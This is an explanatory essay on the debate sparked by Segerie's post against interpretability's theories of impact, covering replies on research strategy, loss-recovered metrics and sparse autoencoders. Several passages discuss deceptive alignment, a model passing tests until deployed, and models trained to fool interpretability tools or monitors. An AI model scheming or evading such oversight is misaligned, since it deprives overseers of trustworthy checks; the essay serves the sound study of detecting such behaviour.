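# Replies by interpretability researchers to Segerie's "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability"

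## What Segerie argued and who replied

Interpretability research tries to understand how an AI model works, mostly by studying its internals. This is needed because nobody writes the rules that a modern model follows. Developers set up a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections (the weights) until the outputs score well. The resulting model often works very well, but people looking inside it see only billions of unlabelled numbers. Many researchers who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe hope that learning to read those numbers would help prevent one.

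On 17 August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that this hope has little support. Segerie taught courses on AI safety and admitted to steering too many students into interpretability. The post appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites where people who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) publish and debate. It grew out of an awkward question from someone in the audience, who asked what the point of interpretability was after Segerie had given a talk on the risks of AI and then a presentation on interpretability.

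### Features, circuits and deception

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field in which researchers work from the bottom up, starting by matching small components of a network to steps of an algorithm that a person can follow. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the subject, describes the goal as a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. The task is a bit like reconstructing a program's source code from its compiled version.

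Other tools are cruder and work from the top down. A probe, for instance, is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations (the values its units take while it processes an input) to detect one chosen property. The distinction matters because Segerie criticised interpretability in general, while some of those who replied discussed only mechanistic interpretability.

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own computation, that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard small example is the induction head, which Neel Nanda, a mechanistic interpretability researcher, discussed in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023). Language models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Suppose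 the text so far runs "blue lamp seven blue". A good guess for the next word is "lamp", since "lamp" followed "blue" last time. Two components called attention heads, which fetch information from earlier positions in the text, produce that guess between them:

1. The first head attaches to each word a record of the word before it. The position of "lamp" now carries the information "preceded by blue".
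2. The second, the induction head, works from the latest word, "blue". It looks for an earlier position with the record "preceded by blue", finds "lamp", and raises the probability that "lamp" comes next.

The induction circuit doesn't depend on what a word like "lamp" means, so it can continue a repeated sequence of random tokens just as well. Segerie concluded that the field might be on track to reverse-engineer "regex", the text-matching patterns programmers use to search documents. One commenter thought this greatly understated what the circuit does, and saw induction heads as early evidence of something resembling reasoning.

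Most of a network is harder to interpret than this. One suspected reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons (its individual units) by overlapping them. If that is right, a single neuron helps represent several unrelated things, and a researcher who inspects neurons one at a time will not find a single clear meaning for each.

Much of this work is concerned with deceptive alignment, also called scheming, in which a model behaves well in training and testing because doing so serves a different goal that it is pursuing. Such a model might pass every behavioural test until its developers had released it and it had room to act. Looking inside the model seems the natural remedy, and Segerie took detecting deception to be the main motivation for interpretability research.

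### Nanda's list

A theory of impact explains how a line of research would reduce risk from AI. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), Neel Nanda, who was at the AI company Anthropic, collected the theories then in circulation. Nanda wrote the list in one to three hours and described its contents as scattered and early-stage. The list has 20 arguments, although its introduction gives the number as 19, and the last is credited to Tao Lin.

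They vary widely in ambition. The first is that interpretability would speed up all other alignment research, because seeing why a model gives a bad answer provides richer data than seeing only the answer. The second is better prediction, since knowing how networks work, and how that changes with size, might let researchers extrapolate to systems that do not exist yet. The fourth is auditing for deception. In another, "microscope AI", people would train a system on a hard task, study how it does the task, and then do it themselves without letting the system act in the world. Number 14 is the question of whether anyone needs a theory of impact for understanding black boxes at all.

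Nanda also had a small discussion group rate the theories out of ten. Boosting other research ranked first, auditing for deception second and better prediction seventh. Nanda warned readers not to take these off-the-cuff scores seriously. Segerie's post began as a critique of Nanda's list of theories. He responds to all 20 in an appendix, but focuses on prediction and deception in the main text.

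### Segerie's theses

The post is long and its sections are largely independent of one another. Its main claims are these:

1. Whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. "Not the most direct way" is Segerie's refrain in the appendix. Someone who wants safety norms for companies should test what models do, and someone who wants rival developers to cooperate should work on governance. One example came from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its censorship filter compared a numerical summary of each picture with a list of taboo concepts and blocked close matches. Segerie thought this a crude method, and still knew of no interpretability tool that offered anything more convenient.

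2. Interpretability does not predict future systems. Nanda's example was that induction heads form abruptly during training, which shows that models can gain abilities suddenly. Segerie replied that researchers had learned this from behaviour. They tracked the model's prediction error throughout training and asked it to copy random tokens, which it could not do until a certain point and then could. Looking inside added only that the heads appeared at the same time. The history of "grokking", in which a network that has memorised its training examples abruptly learns to solve new ones, ran in the same order: people saw the phenomenon first and interpreted it afterwards.

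3. Auditing for deception is out of reach. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had earlier sorted interpretability technology into eight levels, of which only the top two offer some means of combating deception. Segerie put the field at level 2, with negative results already in at level 4. If DeepMind were to announce that it had caught a GPT deceiving people, he thought, ordinary prompting would far more likely have made the discovery. He also expected that overseers would find it much easier to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, than to probe its internals.

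4. Enumerative safety is "doomed from the start". This is the idea of listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous. Segerie's chief objection was that a feature is not good or bad in itself. One that responds to guns may mean only that the model can recognise a gun. The dangerous things are high-level abilities such as hacking, or a model's awareness of its own situation, and these draw on innocent pieces of knowledge like today's date, which nobody could remove without making the model worse at its job. Superposition adds a practical obstacle, since an inspector would have to check combinations of neurons, and there are far too many of those.

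5. Interpretability may do harm. It can give a false sense of control: Segerie recalled spending five hours on the mechanism of induction heads and coming away with an unearned feeling of understanding. Companies can use safety research to make their other work look respectable. Insights into how models work can also make models stronger, and he believed that research on induction heads had already led to better designs.

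6. Too many junior researchers do it. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme in AI safety, were about interpretability. At the research hackathons of a group called Apart Research, the interpretability events drew 3.12 times as many participants as the other technical ones. The person who had just run ARENA objected in the comments that those projects exist to teach engineering skills, and that participants came away with a better opinion of technical safety research as a whole.

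7. Coordination and governance matter more. People fully understand how atomic bombs work, Segerie pointed out, and the bombs are still dangerous. Enough coordination would keep humanity alive, he argued, whereas no amount of interpretability is enough by itself. He recommended technical work that supports regulation, tests for dangerous capabilities and public outreach, all with the aim of slowing AI development down. He granted that a version of this argument applies to alignment research in general.

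The evidence under these headings is uneven. The figures on junior researchers are counts of a few events, and they measure popularity, which is weak evidence of whether the work is useful. The claim about prediction rests on two or three episodes. The objection to enumerative safety is a conceptual argument that would still need an answer if the tools became much better.

Segerie also meant some of this as provocation. He wrote in his opening note that he "erred on the side of making claims that were too strong" so that readers would disagree and discuss precise points, and he warned that some of the ideas he attacked had no supporters. He still thought it was promising to look for where a model represents its goal and swap in a better one, and he valued interpretability as a way to draw students into the subject. He concluded that there should probably be "a non-zero amount of researchers"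 in the field. So it would be a mistake to read "doomed" and "out of reach" as careful forecasts, although Segerie later graded them more or less as if they were.

### The exchanges, from August 2023 to early 2025

The post drew some ninety comments. The highest-rated reply on the Alignment Forum came from Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, who thought it the wrong way to reason about new science, though he agreed that junior researchers were probably overweighting interpretability. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind described his team's work as a bet on new tools for alignment. Hubinger, whom Segerie had quoted as a witness against interpretability, answered that the other ways of dealing with deception looked harder still. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, came closer to Segerie's side: he thought the mechanistic kind would have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful,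 and was nowhere near doing so. (He had more hope for top-down methods.)

Other posts also took up the argument. *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* appeared on 29 August, *Three ways interpretability could be impactful* on 18 September and *On Interpretability's Robustness* on 18 October, and all three linked to Segerie's post. *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023), a conversation between Segerie and the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq, followed on 30 October. Bushnaq warned that his views were not mainstream and called most published interpretability work "very, very bad".

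Nanda had given Segerie feedback on the post, and he made his own case at length that winter. On 1 December, Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) published a written dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* The other two participants were Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. The dialogue opens with the complaint that current work fails to explain much of models' performance. At the end of the month, Nanda added a short retrospective to his own list, mentioning Segerie's criticism and saying that he largely agreed with the responses from Ngo and Shah.

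Another essay, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, praises Segerie's post as well argued but disagrees with it, and addresses the general form of the criticism rather than its particulars. The two camps were never very separate. Nanda, Bushnaq and Stephen Casper were all co-authors of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025), which set out what the field had yet to solve. Segerie had reread Casper's critiques of interpretability before writing his own.

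The last contribution to the exchange, or nearly the last, came from Segerie himself. In December 2024 or January 2025, he reviewed his post for LessWrong's yearly review, in which members vote on which posts from 2023 have lasted. He went through it section by section and graded each claim by the probability that he had been right. He used five grades, divided at 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%, with a cross for the lowest and a tick for the highest. He gave a tick to his claim that interpretability does not predict future systems. He put his dismissal of feature enumeration in the middle grade, remarking that he was "maybe wrong". The grades are his assessment of his own work, but they give probabilities for claims he had first made without any.

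## Does research need a stated path to impact?

Segerie's case against Nanda's list assumes that researchers ought to be able to say in advance what their work is for. Richard Ngo rejected the assumption. People in alignment, he wrote in his comment on Segerie's post, rely too heavily on backchaining, which means choosing today's work by reasoning backwards from a desired end state. He wanted more forward-chaining, where researchers look for a place that gives useful feedback and see where it leads. (Most machine learning researchers, he added, have the opposite fault.)

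### Ngo's argument from unforeseen uses

Ngo argued from the history of science that big breakthroughs make things possible that hardly anyone could have pictured beforehand. People could not have listed the uses of electricity before they knew what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to give a practical reason for studying astronomy. Ngo also claimed that interpretability is the best available bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and that this alone is enough to recommend it. If he is right on both counts, the lack of a good explanation of how studying induction heads would make the world safer is only weak evidence against doing the research.

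Segerie had heard the astronomy argument from friends, and his post had already called it too general. He had also complained that the field relied on lucky discoveries. His example was *Interpretability Dreams*, a note by Chris Olah of Anthropic, and he compared its closing section on beauty and curiosity to a hymn. He told Ngo that the argument "proves too much", since one could say the same for any line of research. He thought the only way to find out whether a direction is promising is to examine it and its particular difficulties. Another commenter could not see what distinguished Ngo's open-ended investigation from medieval attempts to build perpetual motion machines, which only a sound theory showed to be impossible.

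Ngo replied that researchers can look for deep problems, fascinating phenomena and, above all, rapid feedback from reality. He said that a standard that refuses to count these as reasons would have ruled out almost all the great science of the past. This narrows the argument, and Segerie's post partly supports him on feedback. Segerie granted that studying networks is inherently easier than studying brains, because researchers can save every activation, run the model as slowly as they like and alter one part to see what changes. The history is weaker support, because people remember electricity and astronomy, which proved useful, and forget the fascinating phenomena that led nowhere.

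One commenter on Segerie's post argued that the James Webb Space Telescope exists because watchmakers, gunsmiths and opticians long ago improved their tools for reasons unrelated to astronomy. On this view, interpretability is more like mechanical engineering than astronomy, and researchers could improve its tools while pursuing modest goals, before anyone finds the important use.

A harsher critic accused Ngo of a "motte and bailey", which means defending a modest claim and then acting as if this had established a bolder one. The claim that understanding neural networks would be good is easy to defend, but Segerie doubted that current interpretability research supplies such understanding in a form that safety work can use any time soon. Ngo blamed the post, which he considered a jumble of sensible arguments, unsupported assertions and straw men. He said too many of its objections took the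 form "I don't see how X", when nobody sees how until someone invents the technique. The critic answered that people had been saying similar things for more than seven years, with too few successes to justify the effort, and supposed that Ngo's view predicted this too. If it does, Ngo needs some other way to tell whether the field is progressing slowly or failing.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who was thinking of doing more interpretability work, read the post to see whether it would dissuade him, and it mostly didn't. He thought much of it amounted to the complaint that existing work is unimpressive, to which his answer was "We can just do better work." He still wished that everyone considering the field would read the post first.

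Ngo also disputed what Segerie had called perhaps his main problem with interpretability, that it reinforces the idea that people must build dangerous AIs and then align them. Segerie wanted systems that are safe by design. Ngo answered that designing for safety requires understanding what goes on inside the network. Another commenter objected that this argument relied too heavily on the word "understanding", and drew a comparison with LK-99, a material that had made headlines that summer as a possible room-temperature superconductor. Someone had remarked that the way to mass-produce superconductors would be to understand how they work. The commenter argued that physicists may never find a satisfactory model, and that even if they do, people can fail for decades at the separate problem of designing a material with economically useful properties. The commenter added that there are other ways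 to find new superconductors, some of which need only a catalogue of how materials behave.

The commenter thought neural networks were in the same position. Mechanistic interpretability gives one kind of explanation, and someone must still turn it into a safe design. People can also reason about safety in other ways, for example with statistical arguments about how plausible it is that a model could manipulate its own training. This seems right, and it counts against Ngo's claim that the prospect of understanding is enough by itself, though it doesn't make the understanding worthless.

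### Theory as a more direct route

A commenter called interstice accepted Ngo's goal and questioned his means. If researchers want a principled theory of deep learning, they should probably work on one directly, instead of hoping that it will emerge from a pile of interpreted circuits. The example was the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical account of very wide networks. In such a network, training moves each weight so little that the output depends on the weights almost linearly. The influence of a training example x on the output for another input x′ then comes down to a fixed quantity,

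K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇f lists how fast the output changes as each weight changes. A messy training process becomes something a mathematician can analyse.

Under interstice's plan, researchers would use interpretability to investigate what the theory doesn't explain. If the kernel explained 80% of a model's behaviour, they would look inside the network for the causes of the other 20%. Interstice agreed that collecting observations is essential, but said it works better when researchers have a provisional theory they can use to recognise which observations are surprising.

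Ngo doubted that this route was more direct. A grand theory has to connect networks with the world they learn about, and he did not think the kernel could help much with that. The older statistical learning theory had been worse than useless for predicting that deep networks would succeed. He was more hopeful about a paper by Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick that links the networks' success to properties of the physical world such as symmetry and locality. He also argued that interpretability does more than catalog individual examples, because its best work concerned general phenomena like superposition and induction heads.

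A third participant, Zach, supplied the best evidence in the exchange, an interpretability result that a good theory would have to explain. Researchers had trained a network only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, and found that it formed an internal representation of the board. When they altered that representation, the model's predictions changed accordingly, so the model was using it. Zach conceded, when asked, that they had not shown how the network computes the board. Still, the representation is hard to explain with the kernel theory, which treats what the neurons respond to as fixed by their random starting values. Almost no random neuron would happen to detect the state of an Othello board.

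By the end of the exchange, interstice called the kernel a provisional theory at best and had named several rivals, but still thought it was a useful baseline. Real networks usually beat the kernel by a few percentage points of accuracy, and the examples it gets wrong may be the ones that need interacting circuits. Ngo asked whether the theory could explain why language models manage one real-world task and fail at another. interstice didn't know of such an explanation, but said much the same was true of most interpretability work. The Othello result supports Ngo's claim that looking inside a network can inform a theory. It doesn't settle whether interpretability is the best route to one, and nobody in the exchange said how the finished theory would make a model safe.

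### Shah's bet on new tools

Segerie asked DeepMind and OpenAI for a written plan of what they expected their interpretability research to achieve. Rohin Shah gave a partial one, stressing that he could not speak for Google DeepMind or even its interpretability team. He saw the work mainly as a bet on affordances, meaning new things one can do with a model, which alignment techniques can then build on.

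One of Shah's examples concerned debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge. If a tool could identify which topics a model was internally "thinking about" when it answered, each debater could criticise the other's hidden reasoning as well as its stated arguments. Shah admitted it was unclear how much this would add to ordinary cross-examination.

Another affordance would be a tool that finds the "cruxes" of a decision, the considerations that determine a model's output. For example, the tool might show that a filter for violent stories relies largely on mentions of weapons. A tester could then write a story in which someone drowns a rival. The story is violent but mentions no weapons, so if the filter passes it, the tester has found a fault. Redwood Research had already tried something similar with saliency, a crude measure that estimates how strongly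 each token affects the verdict. Shah hoped that more detailed methods would help more robustly. After an AI had done something alarming, the same ability might let investigators work out whether it had been deceiving people, exploiting a badly written objective or missing a fact.

Like Ngo, Shah did not try hard to derive today's projects from such stories, because nobody can predict what several more years of work will make possible. Unlike Ngo, he would not have chosen basic interpretability research if his goal had been a principled theory of deep learning. He wanted to push the limits of what the tools can do, so he had become a little less enthusiastic about projects that trace by hand how a model carries out a small algorithmic task. People still learned general facts from these projects, for instance that a model often contains several algorithms of different strengths for the same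 job, but the projects kept reusing well-tested techniques.

Shah was keener on downstream tasks, which are practical tasks outside interpretability, such as fixing a fault in a model. He didn't expect interpretability to beat other methods at these yet. He wrote that a downstream task "keeps you honest", because researchers who have misunderstood the model will fail at it. They would also learn from practice which problems they need to solve and which they can put aside. Some colleagues thought that chasing practical results would draw effort away from fundamental obstacles like superposition, and he had some sympathy with them.

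Segerie had objected that interpretability can help make models more capable, and that developers who train a model against an interpretability tool are partly training it to fool the tool. Shah replied that both objections seem to apply to any technique for building aligned models. He added that if Segerie's real aim was a very long pause in AI development, Segerie should have called his post "against almost every theory of impact of alignment".

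Segerie largely conceded this. He thought most alignment work was less important than governance, and he had picked interpretability as "a comparatively narrow target to train my writing". His first goal was coordination and a culture of safety, with a pause as the fallback if alignment made no significant progress. He suggested that DeepMind use its prestige for technical papers that support regulation and leave interpretability, which needs little prestige or computing power, to people outside the large companies. This position is coherent, but it is a reason to prefer governance to alignment research as a whole and gives no special reason to single out interpretability. Ngo thought most research on coordination was shallow because it helps people act now but does little to help them act better later.

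### Shlegeris's test

The question came up again in the December dialogue between Greenblatt and colleagues. Nanda wondered whether the participants really disagreed about whether research needs a careful case that works backward from the intended impact at all. He thought researchers had a decent reason to continue if something seemed promising and would get feedback from reality, even if he struggled to say what that something was.

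Buck Shlegeris agreed that a careful backchained case isn't necessary. But he wanted a field to have either a way to stay empirically grounded, most easily by being useful for some task and getting better at it over time, or a clear argument that the research will eventually be useful. He worried about work with neither. Greenblatt was more permissive. Segerie's post had dissuaded him from writing something similar, but he faulted it for not stressing that very speculative bets can deserve some resources when people have only "vibes" to go on. He still thought that *some* people in the field should care where it was heading.

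Nobody in the dialogue defended the strict demand that Ngo had attacked. Shlegeris's test is more useful than either extreme because a field can fail it. The test also shows that Ngo's "rapid feedback" is ambiguous. A researcher can learn from an experiment within hours whether a circuit works as supposed, even if the result doesn't let anyone do anything new with the model. Shah's downstream tasks give the kind of feedback Shlegeris meant.

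As a concrete example, Nanda proposed investigating why a chat model refuses some requests. He suggested taking the small open model Llama 2 7B Chat, changing a key word in a request from "bomb" to "carrot", and tracing which components respond. Greenblatt suggested judging success by whether the researchers could use their findings to write requests that look entirely innocent but that the model strongly refuses. He was willing to subsidise mechanistic work for a while even if its returns were worse, which he called "industrial policy", but he wanted the researchers to make a serious attempt with simpler methods and compare the results. Shlegeris said he would be "shocked and very impressed" if any of Nanda's proposed projects succeeded by his standards. A later post on refusal, which reported first experiments with the same Llama model, linked to the dialogue.

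### Crowding out and other costs

Interpretability could be worth pursuing and still attract too many people. Ngo, who shared Segerie's concern about junior researchers, blamed a shortage of well-argued alternatives and thought that explaining those would do more good than attacking interpretability. Callum McDougall, the organiser who had defended ARENA's student projects, offered himself as a counterexample to the idea that the field pulls people away from other safety research: he had taken up mechanistic interpretability "instead of a finance career". He conceded that the latest course might have focused too much on it. He also reported that the five full-time participants in the first ARENA course had all gone on to work he was excited about, some of it in interpretability and some elsewhere. This is thin evidence, and it comes from someone who ran the course. In his later review, Segerie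 stood by his call for a more varied field and was pleased that ARENA and two other training programmes had broadened their teaching.

Segerie backed down further on the question of harm. One worry in 2023 was that translating a network into a clean, readable program would also make the AI faster and leaner, and that people would use the efficiency gains to build a bigger one. In his review, Segerie judged that he had probably been wrong to fear that useful interpretability would do much to boost capabilities. Deleting an ability from a model looked easier to him than adding one. But he would not be very surprised if interpretability led to a new way of building AI that learns from far less data, and he still thought the research could give people a false sense of control.

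Segerie made a more important concession to Ngo and Shah. He wrote that understanding how models work has "genuine value that I was dismissing", and he had warmed to some exploratory work because it might open up options that nobody yet knows about. This is close to Shah's original argument. But he still believed that the large AI companies had reduced risk much more by publishing safety policies and testing their systems than by doing interpretability.

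### The turn to usefulness

At least one prominent team, Nanda's at Google DeepMind, has since moved towards Shlegeris's first option. In December 2025 Nanda described his new approach as much more "pragmatic". He had become pessimistic about ambitious reverse engineering and recommended that newcomers build on more practical work instead. Nanda now wanted a closer connection between research and use, though he had earlier told Shlegeris that having something promising was reason enough to do the research.

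The change revived the worry that Shah's colleagues had raised. In early 2026 a reader called TristanTrim returned to the 2023 dialogue and objected to Shlegeris's advice that the easiest way to stay grounded is to be useful for a task. TristanTrim cited *What Failure Looks Like*, a well-known essay on AI risk that warns about what happens when people optimise what they can easily measure. Nanda replied that the essay is about the objectives developers use to train AI systems, whereas checking whether a research idea lets anyone do something new is only a way of choosing between techniques.

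TristanTrim was not persuaded, because research fields also select for methods that seem to work, somewhat as evolution keeps the variants that survive. A field that rewards usefulness might fill up with techniques for adjusting behaviour and attractive pictures of models, while missing much of what goes on inside them. TristanTrim would rather reward researchers for knowing true things about models, but admitted that this is hard to build incentives around. Nanda's distinction is sound within its limits, but TristanTrim's point about selection does not depend on any model being trained. How much the point matters depends on the tasks. Fixing a fault is a poor test of understanding if trial and error would work just as well, which is one reason Greenblatt insisted on comparisons with simpler methods.

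*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a similar complaint about a newer tool, the activation oracle, which takes in a model's activations and answers questions about the model's internal state. Such a tool may be useful without explaining any mechanism, and it may report thoughts the model never had. The essay asks researchers to be honest about whether they are trying to understand the model or improve a score, but it doesn't reject pragmatic work.

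There is also a case for leaving the theory until later. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes people who regard AI as a branch of engineering, guided by concrete results, and who think that at this early stage it takes less effort to gather evidence messily than to stop and look for deeper theories. The essay considers this "wait and see" position reasonable, but adds that anyone who holds it should hope somebody else is willing to bet on looking for those theories now.

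## How much of a model must be explained?

Ryan Greenblatt thought that mechanistic interpretability would need very ambitious success to be useful, a higher standard than anyone else set in the replies under Segerie's post. Others doubted that the standard needed to be so high, and much of the argument was about what the existing figures meant.

### Greenblatt's standard

Greenblatt's standard for success is that researchers can divide a model, or its behaviour, into parts and understand almost any part picked at random. They should understand 90% of the "bits of optimization" that training put into the part. Roughly, someone who understood a whole AI this well could build one that works as well as the original would have if it had been trained with only 90% of the computing power.

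That standard is strict, because the last tenth of the computing power used in training improves a model's predictions only slightly. To pass, an explanation must therefore account for nearly all of the model's predictive performance, well above 99% by Greenblatt's estimate. Choosing the parts to explain at random also matters, because researchers tend to explain the ones that look easiest.

Researchers would also have to combine the parts into an overall account that they can use to answer questions about the model. Greenblatt guessed that human concepts could compress this account to a thousandth of the model's size in bits at best. Allowing ten bits per word, he estimated that a model with a trillion parameters (its weights) would need at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. That figure is correct only if each parameter counts as about one bit (a trillion bits, divided by 1,000 and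 then by ten). Developers often store a parameter in 16 bits, which would raise the total to 1.6 billion words, though much of that storage may be redundant. The factor of a thousand is also a guess, so the estimate gives only the rough scale of the task. One person reading 250 words a minute could read 100 million words in a little over three years of full-time work.

Existing research fell far short of this. Greenblatt complained that explanations usually performed worse than far smaller models, even though researchers had cherry-picked what to explain. For example, the work on curve detectors, neurons in an image model that respond to curved lines, explained about half the loss and, he guessed, well under a tenth of the optimisation.

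### The 98% problem

In the December 2023 dialogue, Greenblatt and colleagues argued over how to score an explanation. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, so lower is better. To test an explanation of one component, researchers can swap the component for a program that does only what the explanation says, then measure the loss again. For comparison, they also replace the component's output with its average value, which wipes out the information it carried. Loss recovered is the share of that damage which the explanation repairs:

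loss recovered = (loss with average − loss with explanation) / (loss with average − original loss).

A perfect explanation scores 100%, and one that does no better than the average scores zero.

Buck Shlegeris claimed that induction heads, the field's standard example, don't really exist if the term means heads that the induction hypothesis explains well. He guessed that a program doing strict induction would recover perhaps 10–20% of the loss, and Greenblatt thought this about right, based on Redwood's earlier experiments. More detailed hypotheses do better. In a test on a two-layer model that Segerie had cited, researchers refined their account of the heads four times and restored 86% of the loss, but Segerie found the resulting diagram "quite terrifying".

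Neel Nanda offered a better example, an attention head in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, that performs copy suppression. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, this head makes that word less likely. Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing restricted the head to behaviour of this kind and recovered 77% of the loss. The figure fell to 30–40% when they used a more specific account of what determines where the head attends. Shlegeris would not call that a complete explanation, and thought the standard might be closer to "many nines of reliability".

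He wanted so much because most of the loss is easy to recover. On this measure, GPT-2 Small is already most of the way to GPT-4, since a lot of prediction needs only basic grammar and the like. Greenblatt put a rough number on the problem. An explanation of GPT-4 that recovers less than 98%, measured against a baseline that knows only how often words or pairs of words occur, predicts text no better than GPT-3.5. (He added that he should double-check the figure.)

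An invented example shows why the threshold is so high. Suppose the word-counting baseline has a loss of 7.0, an old model 2.1 and a new model 2.0. The new model improves on the baseline by 5.0. An explanation that recovers 98% of that improvement has a loss of 2.1, the same as the old model. One that recovers 90% has a loss of 2.5, which is much worse. So researchers could reach 98% by explaining only what the old model could already do, and learn nothing about the new abilities that might be dangerous. They might also have explained some of the new abilities, but the percentage alone isn't enough to determine whether they have.

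### Nanda's replies

Nanda called this "a compelling point" but pushed back. He thought GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5 in a few crucial places, where it got things right that GPT-3.5 got wrong, rather than slightly better everywhere. He cited research that had found this pattern in far smaller models. If it also holds for large ones, an average over all text is a poor measure, and researchers should look at the crucial places directly.

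Greenblatt agreed in principle that if GPT-4 solves 50% of a set of programming problems and GPT-3.5 solves 20%, then an explanation that can solve 40% must contain something GPT-3.5 lacks. But he expected such scores to be fragile, which would make it much harder to preserve 80% of a model's performance on a hard task than to recover 80% of its loss on web text. Shlegeris proposed a direct test, which was to derive an explanation from a large model, add it to a small one, and see whether this closes 80% of the gap between them. He and Greenblatt expected the attempt to fail, and Nanda was "not super optimistic" either.

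Nanda also questioned the measurement. When researchers replace part of a network, the rest has to run under conditions that didn't occur in training. For example, one head may normally cancel some of another's output, so replacing the first does damage unrelated to the quality of the explanation. Shlegeris didn't see why anyone should blame the method before blaming the explanation. Greenblatt was open to retraining the rest of the network around the explanation, which might separate damage caused by the method from damage caused by a poor explanation. Nanda agreed that it would be "very bad" if the unexplained half could contain a different algorithm.

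He argued more broadly that explaining an important part of a model, or the gist of it, may be enough, and that models clearly have some structure. They could have been disordered throughout, but parts like induction heads recur from model to model. Greenblatt agreed that trained models have more structure than random ones but wanted a much higher standard. Structure gives researchers something to work on, but it is weak evidence that they will be able to explain the abilities people worry about, which may be the least orderly part of the model.

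Nanda also basically agreed that mechanistic interpretability was not yet useful for anything outside interpretability, though he hesitated to call it "very far" from useful. He expected models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" with complicated interactions, and said he would be notably less optimistic if he became convinced that the field needed to explain 99% of a model.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who joined in the comments, thought explaining 99% was a reasonable everyday standard. He blamed primitive methods for researchers falling short of it and wanted them to keep investigating whatever they had not explained. Rohin Shah answered that people had tried this, and that with existing methods they reach 99% only by including so much of the network that the explanation is no longer simple. He suspected that the models themselves were messy, and he was not convinced that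 useful applications required 99%.

### Uses that might not need 99%

Greenblatt listed several ways in which the field might succeed without meeting his standard, each with his reservations. They included these:

- Researchers might explain more than 98% of only those components that matter for safety. He doubted that they could do so without understanding the other components.
- They might rule out bad behaviour without much understanding, as people partly can when they read a model's chain of thought. He saw no particular reason to expect this to work, since interesting things could remain in the unexplained part, but he was keen for someone to test it.
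- Modest applications might need far less. In that case he was not sure why anyone would start from the bottom up.
- The percentages might improve in bigger models. He expected bigger models to be harder, if anything.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought that most people in the field had never counted on explaining nearly all of a model, and suggested another use for interpretability. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model represents a statement as true. The model may have one feature for "this is true" and another for "humans believe this", and the two may match on every example people can label. A probe trained on those examples could learn either. Someone who could see how the model computes each feature might notice that one depends on social reasoning, and discard it.

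Greenblatt thought this was fairly reasonable but feared that researchers would find something like 30,000 features that all looked a bit like truth, with no clear line between the real one and the rest. He also asked why researchers should start from features when they could train a probe and examine its connections in the same way. Marks had not considered this and said it would be very exciting if it worked.

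Enumerative safety, the plan to inspect every feature, had few defenders. Nanda thought it would require explaining something like 99.9% of the model, because the unexplained part could contain scheming. Shah was also pessimistic about it. Abram Demski agreed with Segerie about the version Segerie had attacked, but his own plan was closer to finding a model's goal and changing it, which he said Segerie had barely criticised. Shlegeris doubted that there was a single threshold. He thought it was more useful to ask how much more confident people should become in a model's safety as they can explain more of it.

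### Do sparse autoencoders find the model's own concepts?

Any list of features depends on having the right units. In the October 2023 conversation *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Lucius Bushnaq argued that neurons are the wrong units. He compared asking what a neuron means to inspecting a laptop's transistors and wondering which one is the Safari transistor. In his analogy, a better approach would be to translate the transistors' activity back into program code, where separate programs and subroutines become visible.

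Bushnaq was confident that neural networks have a description much simpler than their list of weights, because they work on data they have never seen. A polynomial with 175 billion coefficients fitted to GPT-3's training data would amount to a lookup table and fail on anything new. GPT-3 has as many parameters but does not fail on new data, so Bushnaq said that, according to learning theory, it must be running something much simpler.

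Segerie thought some knowledge has no short description, as when chess players memorise endgames or linguists fail to describe a language completely. He pointed to a study of how GPT-2 decides whether to continue a sentence with "Mary" or "John". The circuit it found was already huge and still incomplete. He thought rewriting a system from scratch looked easier than reverse-engineering it. Bushnaq replied that memorised facts are a database, which researchers can set aside while they study the rest. He conceded that almost no one had yet reverse-engineered anything properly. The one result he trusted was Nanda's, on a tiny network that does modular addition (the kind of sum used for clock times). Bushnaq's argument gives reason to believe a short description exists, but it doesn't guarantee that people can find it.

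By then many researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. If a network stores its features in superposition, those entries should be the features. Bushnaq called superposition "basically not real and a confused concept". In the comments on the December dialogue, he used an imaginary network to explain what an SAE might be finding instead.

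The network draws animals. Its first thirty layers summarise a request as fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and length of tail, and the next thirty turn those numbers into a picture. An SAE trained on the later layers would probably learn features for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". But those layers have no concept of a giraffe, only settings for traits such as fur and tails. With the right settings, they would draw a unicorn even if the training data contained none. A researcher who trusted the SAE would have a list of animals but would not know how the network draws them.

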